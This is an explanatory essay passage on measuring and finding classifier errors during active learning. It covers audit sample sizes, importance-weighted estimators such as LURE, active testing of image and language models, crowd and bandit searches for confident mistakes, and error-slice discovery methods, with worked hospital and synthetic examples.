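Summaries can also misrepresent the model's reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They then produced three summaries of it, each of which agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of test cases. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of the summaries, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

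| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9% |
| A summary with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| A summary with none of these | 70% |
| A summary with relevant criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

A summary can leave out race and still predict the model's answers if other features are correlated with race. If two features always have the same value, a summary that uses one can match a model that uses the other on every case. So even $\rho = 0$ wouldn't guarantee that the summary uses the same features as the model.

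Each group in the study had only about ten people. Because Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the summaries to mislead, the study doesn't show how often an honest method would leave out race by accident. But the formula for choosing a summary doesn't prevent this, because it scores only agreement and simplicity. In a smaller follow-up, six other students could explore different summaries, for instance by asking how the model treated people of different races, and only one trusted the model.

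### The cost to the supervisor

Popordanoska and colleagues accept that global explanations require more effort from the supervisor and more computing than local ones. They argue that the extra effort is worthwhile where overestimating a bad model would have very serious consequences. To reduce the effort, the system could summarise only the regions where mistakes do the most harm, or start with a few coarse rules and let the supervisor examine suspicious ones in more detail. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes a similar tool, which arranges rules in a hierarchy and helps data scientists look for errors in subgroups.

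Zooming in could recover the missing rule about postoperative reports, but only if the supervisor thinks to examine the rule about haemorrhages more closely, and the coarse version of that rule gives them no reason to do so.

Popordanoska and colleagues also suggest mixing the two approaches. The model would normally choose the queries, and the supervisor would take over at regular intervals, on request, or when new labels have stopped changing the model much. The last signal should work on the red clusters. It would also appear when a model had learned its task, but looking at the summary would then be harmless and only take some time. They did not test any of these schemes.

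Attenberg and Provost did test a mixed scheme for guided learning, in the opposite order. Simulated searchers supplied examples until further searching brought little improvement, and then the system switched to uncertainty sampling. On the newsgroup posts, with a search costing eight times as much as a label, the mixed scheme reached a given quality at a much lower cost than either approach alone. They also found a mixture better than either approach in their commercial system for rating web pages. Searching first makes sense when a class is so rare that the model has hardly any examples of it, but searching later may help more with mistakes that become noticeable only once the model works well elsewhere.

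### Tests of rule-based summaries with people

No published study appears to have had people both find a model's high-confidence mistakes from a summary and supply them as training examples. Researchers have tested some of the skills this requires.

People can read a summary of realistic length. In a study of the tool *RuleMatrix* (2018), participants saw 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, that approximated a neural network for predicting diabetes. They completed 12 tasks about the model's behaviour in just under 15 minutes on average. Two of them suggested adding a way to search the rules, and Popordanoska and colleagues also say their method needs search tools. However, the summary may change each time the model retrains, so the supervisor might have to reread it every round. Even at five minutes a round, 100 rounds would take over eight hours. Supplying several mistakes per round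 would shorten the process.

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) found that, on average, participants were worse at picking out the relevant features from global explanations, which summarize the whole model, than from local ones. Many still preferred the longer global explanations, even when they didn't fully understand them. In explanatory guided learning, a supervisor who likes a summary without understanding it may trust the model and still fail to find its mistakes.

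Several later systems let people edit the rules instead of finding counterexamples. Teso and colleagues describe a tic-tac-toe study in which people were more satisfied with a system when they could create, change or delete its rules, but satisfaction doesn't show whether they judged the system more accurately. *AIMEE* (2023) studied how rules help AI developers explain and edit models. In an early study for *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 people wrote and edited rules that they could understand and agree with, while trying to make the rules more accurate. The researchers then tested how well the participants understood a model trained with those rules.

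Changing a rule can correct many cases at once, but a plausible edit can also make the model worse. RuleEdit, a system by Lee and Teo, shows users how an edit is likely to affect the model's performance before they commit to it. It also flags cases where the model's prediction conflicts with the rules, which could help a supervisor find where a summary doesn't match the model.

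## How can the model's true error rate be measured during active learning?

The simplest way is to label a random audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random from those the model will face and used only to measure its error, never for training. A team can also estimate the error from the cases the system chose to have labeled, by weighting each one according to how likely it was to be picked, but this works only if every case had some chance of selection.

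### How many random labels are enough?

In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the model had a true error of 10.8%, but the queries never reached the region where it made most of its mistakes. If the supervisor labels $n$ random cases, the standard error of the resulting estimate, meaning the typical size of its random deviation from the true error $R$, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.108 \times 0.892}{100}} \approx 0.031$$

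for 100 labels, or about 3 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would put the error between 5% and 17%. A supervisor who had seen an error of 4% on easy queries would find that figure outside the sample's 95% interval about two times in three. Precision is expensive, because halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. Getting within 2 points of the truth 95% of the time would take about 925.

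A sample can estimate the overall error well and still contain no case from a small region that the model has missed. If the region holds a share $s$ of all cases, $n$ randomly chosen cases all fall outside it with probability $(1-s)^n$.

| Share of cases in the region | Chance that 100 labels all miss it | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
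| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share. By the same rule, if an audit finds no mistakes in 300 predictions, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. A region with 1% of the cases can add at most one percentage point to the error rate, so missing it matters mainly when its mistakes are very harmful.

Estimating recall on a rare class takes far more labels than estimating the error rate. In the Osaka data, where 6.4% of reports belonged to the most serious category, 100 random reports would include about six of these. If the classifier caught half of them, its estimated recall would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 1,560 random labels.

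### Is an audit worth its labels?

Popordanoska and colleagues doubted that a held-out set could replace a global explanation, but they needed a test set themselves to measure narrative bias. In their second paper, each test set for the artificial data had about 208 labelled points, about twice the number of queries (100). A hospital has to pay for such labels, which are free in a simulation.

Labeling an audit set can use up all the labels that active learning saves. In Osaka, the ratio rule saved about 267 labels compared with random choice. A 300-label audit would use up all of them, while a 100-label audit would leave a saving of about 167. If the team chose its training examples at random, it might not need a separate audit, because cross-validation on a random sample gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the error rate.

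An audit can also mislead if the team keeps adding random labels and stops when the result looks good, because the usual confidence interval is then no longer valid. For roughly normal data, a 95% interval checked at five evenly spaced points misses the true value at least once about 14% of the time, instead of 5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) discusses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often one checks. A simpler remedy is to fix the sample size in advance.

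### Reweighting the queries

Suppose that the query rule in the 1,000-case example has a random element. Each query comes from the learned region with probability 0.98 and from the unseen region with probability 0.02, and is a typical case of its region. The expected error on the queries is then

$$0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.038$$

or 3.8%, far below the true 10.8%. The queries over-represent the learned region, which holds 90% of the cases but supplies 98% of the queries. To correct for this, one multiplies each loss by the region's share of the cases divided by its share of the queries. The weights are $0.90/0.98 = 0.918$ and $0.10/0.02 = 5$, and the expected error becomes

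$$0.98 \times 0.918 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 5 \times 0.90 = 0.108$$

This is importance weighting. It doesn't require anyone to know where the regions are, only the probability with which the system picked each query.

Active learning adds a complication, because the system doesn't pick the same case twice and the probabilities change every round. Simply weighting each loss by the inverse of its probability then gives a biased answer. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* derives an estimator that corrects for this, called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator). For $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ cases, it is

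$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + (r_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}, \qquad r_m = \frac{1/(N-m+1)}{q_m}$$

Here $L_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th query, and $q_m$ is the probability with which the system picked that case from the $N-m+1$ still unlabelled. The ratio $r_m$ is the probability of picking the case at random, $1/(N-m+1)$, divided by $q_m$. Every weight is 1 if the choice is random or if the team labels the whole pool.

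In the example, each of the 100 unseen cases has a probability of $0.02/100 = 0.0002$ of being chosen in the first round, a fifth of the 0.001 it would have under random choice. With $M = 100$, an unseen case queried first gets a weight of $1 + (900/999) \times 4 = 4.6$, and a case from the learned region queried first gets 0.93. These weights differ slightly from 5 and 0.918 because the system draws without replacement.

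The estimate is unbiased under four conditions:

1. Every unlabelled case has a positive chance of selection in every round, and the system records that chance. The chance may depend on earlier labels, but not on labels nobody has collected yet.
2. The model stays fixed and did not train on the labels used to test it.
3. The pool is itself a fair sample of the cases the model will face.
4. The labels are correct.

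### Where the correction breaks down

Ordinary uncertainty sampling violates the first condition. It always selects the case with the highest uncertainty score, so that case has a selection probability of 1 and every other case has a probability of 0. A case with probability 0 is never queried, so it has no observed loss to multiply by a weight.

The bias equals the loss that the excluded cases would have contributed. Suppose a rule picks cases at random within the learned region but never picks any from the other region. The reweighted estimate then averages $10.8 - 9.0 = 1.8\%$. This is even lower than the 2% error on the raw queries, because the formula includes the missing cases in the total but counts no mistakes for them.

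The usual fix is to add randomness. Softmax sampling turns the uncertainty scores into selection probabilities, while epsilon-greedy sampling picks a random case with probability $\varepsilon$ and the top-scoring one otherwise. Both satisfy the condition, but the estimate can still be poor. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 queries, about ten are random. The top-scoring cases had a selection probability of about 0.9, so their weights are close to zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the ten random ones. Its standard error is about 10 points, roughly the same as for an audit of ten labels.

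The table shows how precision depends on where the queries come from. The standard errors are for 100 labels and assume a large pool with the same proportions as the example.

| Queries from learned / unseen region | Weights | Expected error before weighting | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% (random) | 1 and 1 | 10.8% | 3.1 points |
| 98% / 2% | 0.92 and 5 | 3.8% | 6.7 points |
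| 99.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 and 100 | 2.1% | 30 points |
| 57% / 43% | 1.57 and 0.23 | 40% | 1.9 points |

In the third row, 90% of runs contain no query from the unseen region, and the estimated error rate is about 1.8%. In most of the remaining 10%, a single mistake with a weight of 100 pushes the estimate above 100%. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but a team has only one run and will probably get the low figure. Uncertainty-based sampling is least likely to query high-confidence mistakes, so reweighting is least reliable where narrative bias is most likely to make the model look good.

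Retraining violates the second condition. Testing the latest model on old queries underestimates its error, while scoring the predictions made before each label arrived measures the average error across all rounds instead of the final model's error. In *Actively Testing Your Model While It Learns*, Yu, Shi and Yu note that work on efficient testing has treated learning and testing separately. They propose a framework that combines the two and gives an unbiased estimate of the model's error during active learning.

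### Active testing

The last row of the table shows that non-random selection can also beat a random sample. By taking 43% of the labels from the region with most of the mistakes, the team gets as much precision from 100 labels as it would from about 256 random ones. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a method that keeps the model fixed and chooses labels that should sharpen the estimate of its error. The final estimate uses LURE.

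If the team already knew which of the 1,000 predictions were wrong, one label would be enough to estimate the error rate, though testing would then be unnecessary. The system would pick only from the model's 108 mistakes, each with a probability of 1/108. The first query would have a loss of 1 and a weight of $108/1000$ (ignoring the correction for drawing without replacement), so the estimate would be exactly 10.8%.

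In practice, a second model, called a surrogate, estimates how likely the first is to be wrong on each case. Suppose the hospital classifier labels a report "routine" with 0.97 confidence, which implies a 0.03 chance of error. If the surrogate gives "routine" a probability of only 0.40, the estimated chance of error rises to 0.60, and the report becomes 20 times as likely to be picked for the test. Kossen and colleagues also give every case a minimum probability of being picked, in case the surrogate is wrong.

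Their results show why the surrogate should differ from the model under test. For a standard neural network trained on 250 pictures of clothes, choosing test cases by the network's own uncertainty was worse than choosing at random. A random forest, a simpler model that makes different mistakes, was the best surrogate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network's own uncertainty understated the loss on some high-confidence mistakes by orders of magnitude. A group of separately trained networks avoided most of these failures. With such groups as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on two easier image sets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

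The precision of the estimate also depends on the exact selection rule. Kossen and colleagues made the probability of selection proportional to the expected loss. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and the surrogate is well calibrated, this rule is almost no better than random selection. In the 1,000-case example, 83% of the labels would come from the unseen region, and the standard error would be 3.1 points, the same as for random selection. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues instead use the square root of the expected squared loss, which here is the square root of the chance of a mistake. Their rule gives the 57/43 split in the table.

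Prediction-Powered Active Testing also uses predicted labels. It estimates the model's error on the whole pool from predicted labels, then corrects that estimate with the human labels. If the estimate based on predicted labels has a correlation of 0.7 with the one based on true labels, the best version of this correction roughly halves the variance. Poor predictions combined with too strong a correction can increase the variance.

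### Savings when testing language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation required for active testing enough to make it practical for large models. Their surrogate is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and is never retrained. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for a target with 70 billion. Across four text classification tasks, the error of the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random testing, with a median reduction of 32%.

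The method failed on one combination of task and model because active testing looks for cases where the model seems to be wrong, and these include cases where the label is wrong. Of the 136 film-review sentences with a high loss, 67% were mislabelled, and the problem disappeared once the researchers removed all 136. Berrada and colleagues also offer a way to judge from a single run how far off an estimate may be. It worked well for most runs once there were at least 100 labels.

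Models that write free-form answers are harder to test this way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two adaptations of LURE did not beat random testing. The surrogate often mispredicted which questions would be hard for the target, and the resulting large weights dominated the estimate. They instead have the surrogate answer each question ten times and sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. They then label random questions within each group and weight each group's error by the number of questions in the group. This gives every question a reasonable chance of selection, so no single weight can become enormous.

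| Test | Target model | Random labels | Labels with grouping | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

The average saving is 22.9%, much smaller than the factors of two to four that Kossen and colleagues reported for image classifiers.

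*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses earlier models' results to choose benchmark questions, and adds a correction that keeps the estimate valid even if the new model behaves differently. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) developed that correction further in *Pro-Active Inference* and tested it on eight data sets. In most settings, their method beat an older one that has to accept or skip cases in a fixed order. But compared with simpler methods, including random sampling, the extra adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

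For a team auditing a single classifier, I think a random sample is the better default. A saving of 15% to 28% would cut an audit of 300 labels to between 216 and 255, but it would require a second model and make the estimate more fragile. Random labels also work equally well for every later version of the classifier, whereas labels chosen for one version's weak spots may give a noisy estimate for the next. Active testing makes more sense when each label is very expensive and a good surrogate already exists. Starting from nothing is difficult, as *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges. The paper divides a budget between cheap automated ratings and expensive accurate ones, and finds that collecting the expensive ones at a fixed random rate still helps substantially when smarter selection is hard.

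### A measurement protocol

The hospital could measure its classifier's error as follows:

1. Before the first query, draw 300 random reports from recent work, not from an old or filtered pool. That gives a 95% chance of including at least one case from any given region that holds 1% of reports. If the budget is tight, 100 reports still give a rough error rate.
2. Have a radiologist label them without seeing the model's predictions, to avoid anchoring. If someone later rechecks the labels, they should recheck a random selection. Rechecking only the cases where the model disagrees can remove apparent mistakes but never reveal hidden ones, so it biases the error downwards.
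3. Keep these reports out of training, and don't use explanation corrections from them either.
4. Run active learning as usual. After 50, 100 and 200 queries, test the current model on the audit sample and record the error rate, the recall for urgent reports and their intervals. This needs no new labels.
5. If the team used these results to decide when to stop or which version to keep, draw a fresh random sample for the final figure. Repeated choices based on one sample favour versions that happen to do well on it.
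6. After deployment, label a few random reports every week, because a new scanner or a new group of patients can make the original sample out of date.

To choose between two versions of the classifier, the team needs extra labels only for cases where the versions' predictions differ, since on the other cases both are right or both are wrong (if all mistakes count equally). *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that most active testing methods are poorly suited to such comparisons because they aim to score a model accurately, while the comparison only requires knowing which model is better.

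The supervisor should see the audit results next to each explained query, since that is where the wrong impression would form. With invented figures, the display could contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Why this report came up | The model was unsure about it, so it isn't a typical report |
| Errors on random reports | 32 of 300, or 11% (95% interval: 7% to 14%) |
| Urgent reports caught in the random sample | 10 of 19, or 53% (95% interval: 29% to 76%) |
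| Errors on the last 50 queries | 2 of 50, or 4%, which doesn't measure overall quality |

The supervisor can see from the wide interval in the third line that the audit is too small to determine how many emergencies the model misses.

At each checkpoint, the system could also show ten random audit reports with their predictions and explanations. At an error rate of 11%, about one of the ten predictions would be wrong. The supervisor would also see the model's reasons on ordinary cases as well as on queries. The experiment proposed earlier could add a group that sees this display, to test whether people give such figures enough weight against 50 persuasive explanations.

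## How can confident mistakes be found on purpose?

A random audit of a few hundred cases can show that a classifier gets 11% of cases wrong, but it rarely reveals where the mistakes cluster. To find out, a team can pay people to hunt for mistakes, or have an algorithm pick confident predictions for people to check. A team that already has many labelled cases can also search them for groups with an unusually high error rate.

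### Paying people to hunt for mistakes

If one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier misses 5% of those pages, someone has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed, as Attenberg and colleagues point out.

They instead paid workers on Mechanical Turk one cent for every five web addresses submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. The early versions worked badly. At first, workers had to wait up to a few hours for a human judge to tell them whether they had succeeded. When the system began showing the classifier's answer immediately, most workers submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version asked for one kind of mistake at a time and paid more for mistakes that the classifier had made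 with more confidence.

Attenberg and colleagues compared pages submitted by workers with pages sampled equally from each band of confidence scores, a common way of checking a classifier. On hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the submitted pages and 9% of the sampled ones. On adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the mistakes that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, whereas most of the mistakes in the sample were near misses.

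The percentages probably overstate how well the workers did. Workers could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% leaves out any pages they tried and dropped. The method doesn't need a pool of cases, but it needs trusted judges and people who can think of cases the developers overlooked.

### Searching the confident predictions

Lakkaraju and colleagues sort the model's confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence scores, and give each group a short description. A bandit algorithm then chooses which group to draw the next case for labelling from, favouring groups where it has found many mistakes and groups it has rarely tried.

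The method assumes that mistakes cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. One test used a classifier trained on pictures in which every dog was black. The researchers searched the pictures that it labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65, and could check the true labels of 20% of them. The algorithm often chose pictures from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and seldom chose white cats, which the classifier recognized. It did better than choosing pictures at random or picking the least confident ones. Across four data sets, mistakes were also more concentrated in a few groups than under random grouping, with entropy 32 to 37% lower.

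A threshold of 0.65 is low, though. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets 35% of its answers wrong at that confidence, so some of these mistakes are expected. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this kind of search gives an incomplete picture of the classifier's failures. If every mistake counts separately, a search gets as much credit for finding the fiftieth misclassified white chihuahua as for finding the first misclassified brown dog. Their method instead scores a set of mistakes by how well it covers the range of cases the model is likely to face, and it outperformed bandit searches on four data sets.

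*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines algorithmic search with examples written by people. It approximates the model's confident predictions with short rules, such as "a film review that contains 'best' but not 'bad' is positive". A worker sees a rule and a review that fits it. If the review is negative, the worker has found a mistake. If not, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, for example by adding that the best thing about the film is that it ends. A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next.

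They scored each method by the number of mistakes found minus the cost of finding them. Their method scored 67.5% higher than that of Lakkaraju and colleagues on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as using the bandit algorithm, so the algorithm doesn't explain the gain. Showing workers the rules helped a lot on two of the three data sets, but not on the film reviews, where the rules had a precision of only 61%. This is some evidence that people can use a summary of a model to find its mistakes, as explanatory guided learning requires. However, the experiment didn't test whether retraining on those mistakes improves the model, and some of the rewritten cases may be unlike any the model will encounter in use.

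Nobody can estimate a model's overall error rate from mistakes found in these ways, because people or algorithms chose cases the model was likely to get wrong. A classifier that fails on 27% of submitted pages might fail on 5% or 0.5% of all pages. Reweighting can't correct this when people search for the cases, because nobody knows how likely a worker is to think of a particular page.

### Searching labelled cases for weak groups

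Researchers call a group of cases with a high error rate an error slice. In the usual definition, which *GH-ESD* (2025) gives before proposing a refinement, a group $S$ qualifies if

$$\text{average loss in } S \;-\; \text{average loss overall} \;>\; \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen in advance. If the hospital classifier is wrong on 11% of all reports but 40% of those from the night shift, the difference is 29 percentage points. To calculate it, the team needs correct labels for a representative set of cases, whereas the searches above collect labels as they go.

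*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the strongest recent methods. It works on models that base their labels on readable concepts, such as a bird's size. The method takes all the mistakes in a labelled validation set and finds the concepts that, if altered, would change the predictions most. It then clusters the mistakes by the model's predictions for those concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which mistakes belong to it.

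The researchers tested it on four image sets with known weak groups, such as land birds photographed over water. For each known group, they took the discovered group that matched it best and measured what share of the discovered group's ten most typical members belonged to the known group. The table shows these shares for models trained in one way. Domino clusters images using a model trained on pictures and captions, GEORGE clusters the classifier's own internal representations, and *HiBug2* (2025) tags the images with attributes and searches combinations of tags.

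| Image set | Konforti and colleagues | Domino | GEORGE | *HiBug2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Faces | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

These scores measure whether the proposals include a real weak group, but not how many of the proposals are real. A user who doesn't already know the weak group can't pick out the best match. The method also needs concept labels for the training data, which in the first set means 112 bird-part labels per picture. *CASPER* (2026) describes LADDER, which avoids this labeling by comparing images with sentences about possible attributes and treating images that seem to lack an attribute as a candidate group.

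A person can also help define a group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with a few examples of a group, then use active learning to choose further cases and ask an annotator whether each belongs. On one group of online comments, a classifier that predicted group membership reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels. But every comment already had a correct toxicity label, and the researchers knew the group in advance.

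### Language models as searchers

Language models can generate test cases instead of searching existing ones. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), one model learns by trial and error to ask image questions that another model answers wrongly. A third model, the verifier, supplies the reward by judging the answers. *ProbeLLM* (2026) also uses a verifier, and groups the failures it finds into recurring patterns.

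*ProbeAgent* (2026) tested AI agents in 347 generated environments and collected 1,244 failures with explanations. The system used these to produce 536 descriptions of how agents fail. One describes an agent that is asked for a JSON file but keeps researching until time runs out and never creates it. That is much more useful than the label "incomplete work", but there are only 2.3 failures per description on average. Many descriptions may therefore rest on one or two events, which is too few to show that a failure recurs.

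These searches don't need a labelled data set, but they depend on the verifier. If the verifier lacks the same information as the tested model, it will accept the wrong answer.

### How often is a proposed group real?

A search through many possible groups will find some that look weak by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how many pass a check. They recorded which questions Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong and listed yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether the text was long. They then searched one part of the data for properties associated with a higher or lower error rate. They confirmed a property only if the difference was larger than shuffled data would produce and remained at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on the rest of the data.

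In an artificial task of looking up codes in linked tables, six of ten properties passed. Five of the six described the same difficulty, long chains of lookups. On 115 questions from LongBench v2, a public test of reading long documents, 20 of 34 properties in one analysis showed a difference of at least 10 points at first, but none remained statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many properties at once. The most promising property, a high density of names, was associated with an error rate 36 points lower in the first part of the data but only 5 points lower in the second.

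Chance could account for most of those 20. Suppose a model gets half of 55 questions wrong, and a property unrelated to the errors splits the questions evenly. The error rates of the two halves will differ by at least 10 percentage points a little over 40% of the time. With 34 such properties, about 15 would show a gap that large.

The check also misses real groups. In simulations with samples of this size, it confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, and it reached an 80% chance of confirmation only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. Some groups on LongBench v2 may therefore have been real even though the check confirmed none. The method is also limited to testing properties that somebody has proposed.

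In *EvalRx*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) have language-model agents propose the properties. Before each test, the agents must state which cases the hypothesis covers, which test the system will use and how large the effect has to be. The system then runs the test and marks the hypothesis supported, refuted or inconclusive. Using fresh cases for this test is optional, so a chance pattern may still pass if the test reuses the cases that suggested the hypothesis. The system does compare its proposed repairs with the original model on separate cases, where they improved results for all 12 combinations of model family and data type, by 5.8 points on average. That is good evidence for the repairs, but it doesn't show what share of the proposed groups were real.

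Groups that look coherent also easily mislead people. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of images, asked them to describe where an object detector failed, and checked 180 of the descriptions on new images. People were right more often when they saw groups from Domino or a similar tool than when they saw random errors. However, a description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. People also often described the same group differently.

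### Would any of them find the red clusters?

In the artificial data example, the model has found only five of the 25 red clusters. It classifies 1,021 points as blue, of which 80 are red. Suppose the model is confident about all of them and the supervisor does not suspect any mistakes.

| Method | What it needs | Would it find the unseen clusters? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human search | People who can find cases, and judges | Only if a searcher knows of them or guesses from the grid |
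| Bandit search | Unlabelled cases, confidence scores, useful features, labels on request | Yes, but hardly faster than random labels |
| Rules plus human invention | The same, plus people who can alter cases | Yes, at about the rate of random labels |
| Search for weak groups | A labelled set, and sometimes concept labels | It would find that red points fail, but not where most of them are |
| Language-model search | A way to generate cases, and a reliable verifier | Probably no faster than random labels |

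The second and third methods don't require the supervisor to suspect a mistake first, because they have people label confident predictions, which uncertainty sampling avoids. Labeling random points in the blue region would turn up a red point about once in 13 tries. After 100 labels, the supervisor would have seen about eight red points from seven different clusters. Bandit search would do only slightly better. Suppose its groups were 25 equal squares with one cluster in each. In each of the 20 squares with an unseen cluster, about one point in ten would be a mistake. The algorithm could learn to avoid the other five squares, but it couldn't narrow the search further because the mistake rate would be about the same in all 20.

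Searching for weak groups would be difficult because the clusters are so small. A labelled set of 208 points, like the test sets of Popordanoska and colleagues, would contain about 16 of the missed red points, fewer than one per cluster. The model's low recall on red would reveal the problem just as well.

Bandit search has a much bigger advantage when the features describe the gap. Suppose the ten urgent reports among the hospital's 880 without "haemorrhage" all mention a "hyperdense basilar artery" and form one of 20 groups. The algorithm starts by drawing one case from every group, so it finds a mistake within 20 labels, compared with about 80 in random order. A language model might do well here too, since the medical texts it was trained on may have included the phrase, even if the supervisor doesn't know it.

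### Naming the common cause

Once a search has found a set of mistakes, local explanations can help show what they have in common. The explanations for white dogs labelled as cats would probably highlight the fur. Those for white cats would too, but the reason is easy to overlook when the label is right. The team can then test the suspected cause by recolouring some of the dogs. If the model now labels them as dogs, colour was the problem. AttributionScanner, a tool mentioned in *VISLIX* (2025), automates the first step by clustering images according to the features the model relied on, which groups images with the same shortcut.

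This works less well when the model has failed to learn a relevant phrase. If the classifier never learned "hyperdense basilar artery", the phrase will have almost no weight in any explanation. The highlighted words may be ordinary ones such as "no haemorrhage", which also appear in thousands of reports that really are routine. A radiologist would have to find the phrase by comparing the misclassified reports.

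Concept-based explanations can separate these causes more clearly. Konforti and colleagues found a group of land birds over water that their model took for water birds. In this group, the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds described that way in the data are water birds. The background alone doesn't explain the mistakes, because the model classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly. In other groups, the model predicted every concept correctly and still gave the wrong label, because the combination was rare in training. The remedy there is to collect more examples of that combination, such as men with blond hair.

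An explanation from a separate language model can be much less helpful. For a group of misclassified pictures of women, one such method gave "native" as the cause and Domino gave "man".
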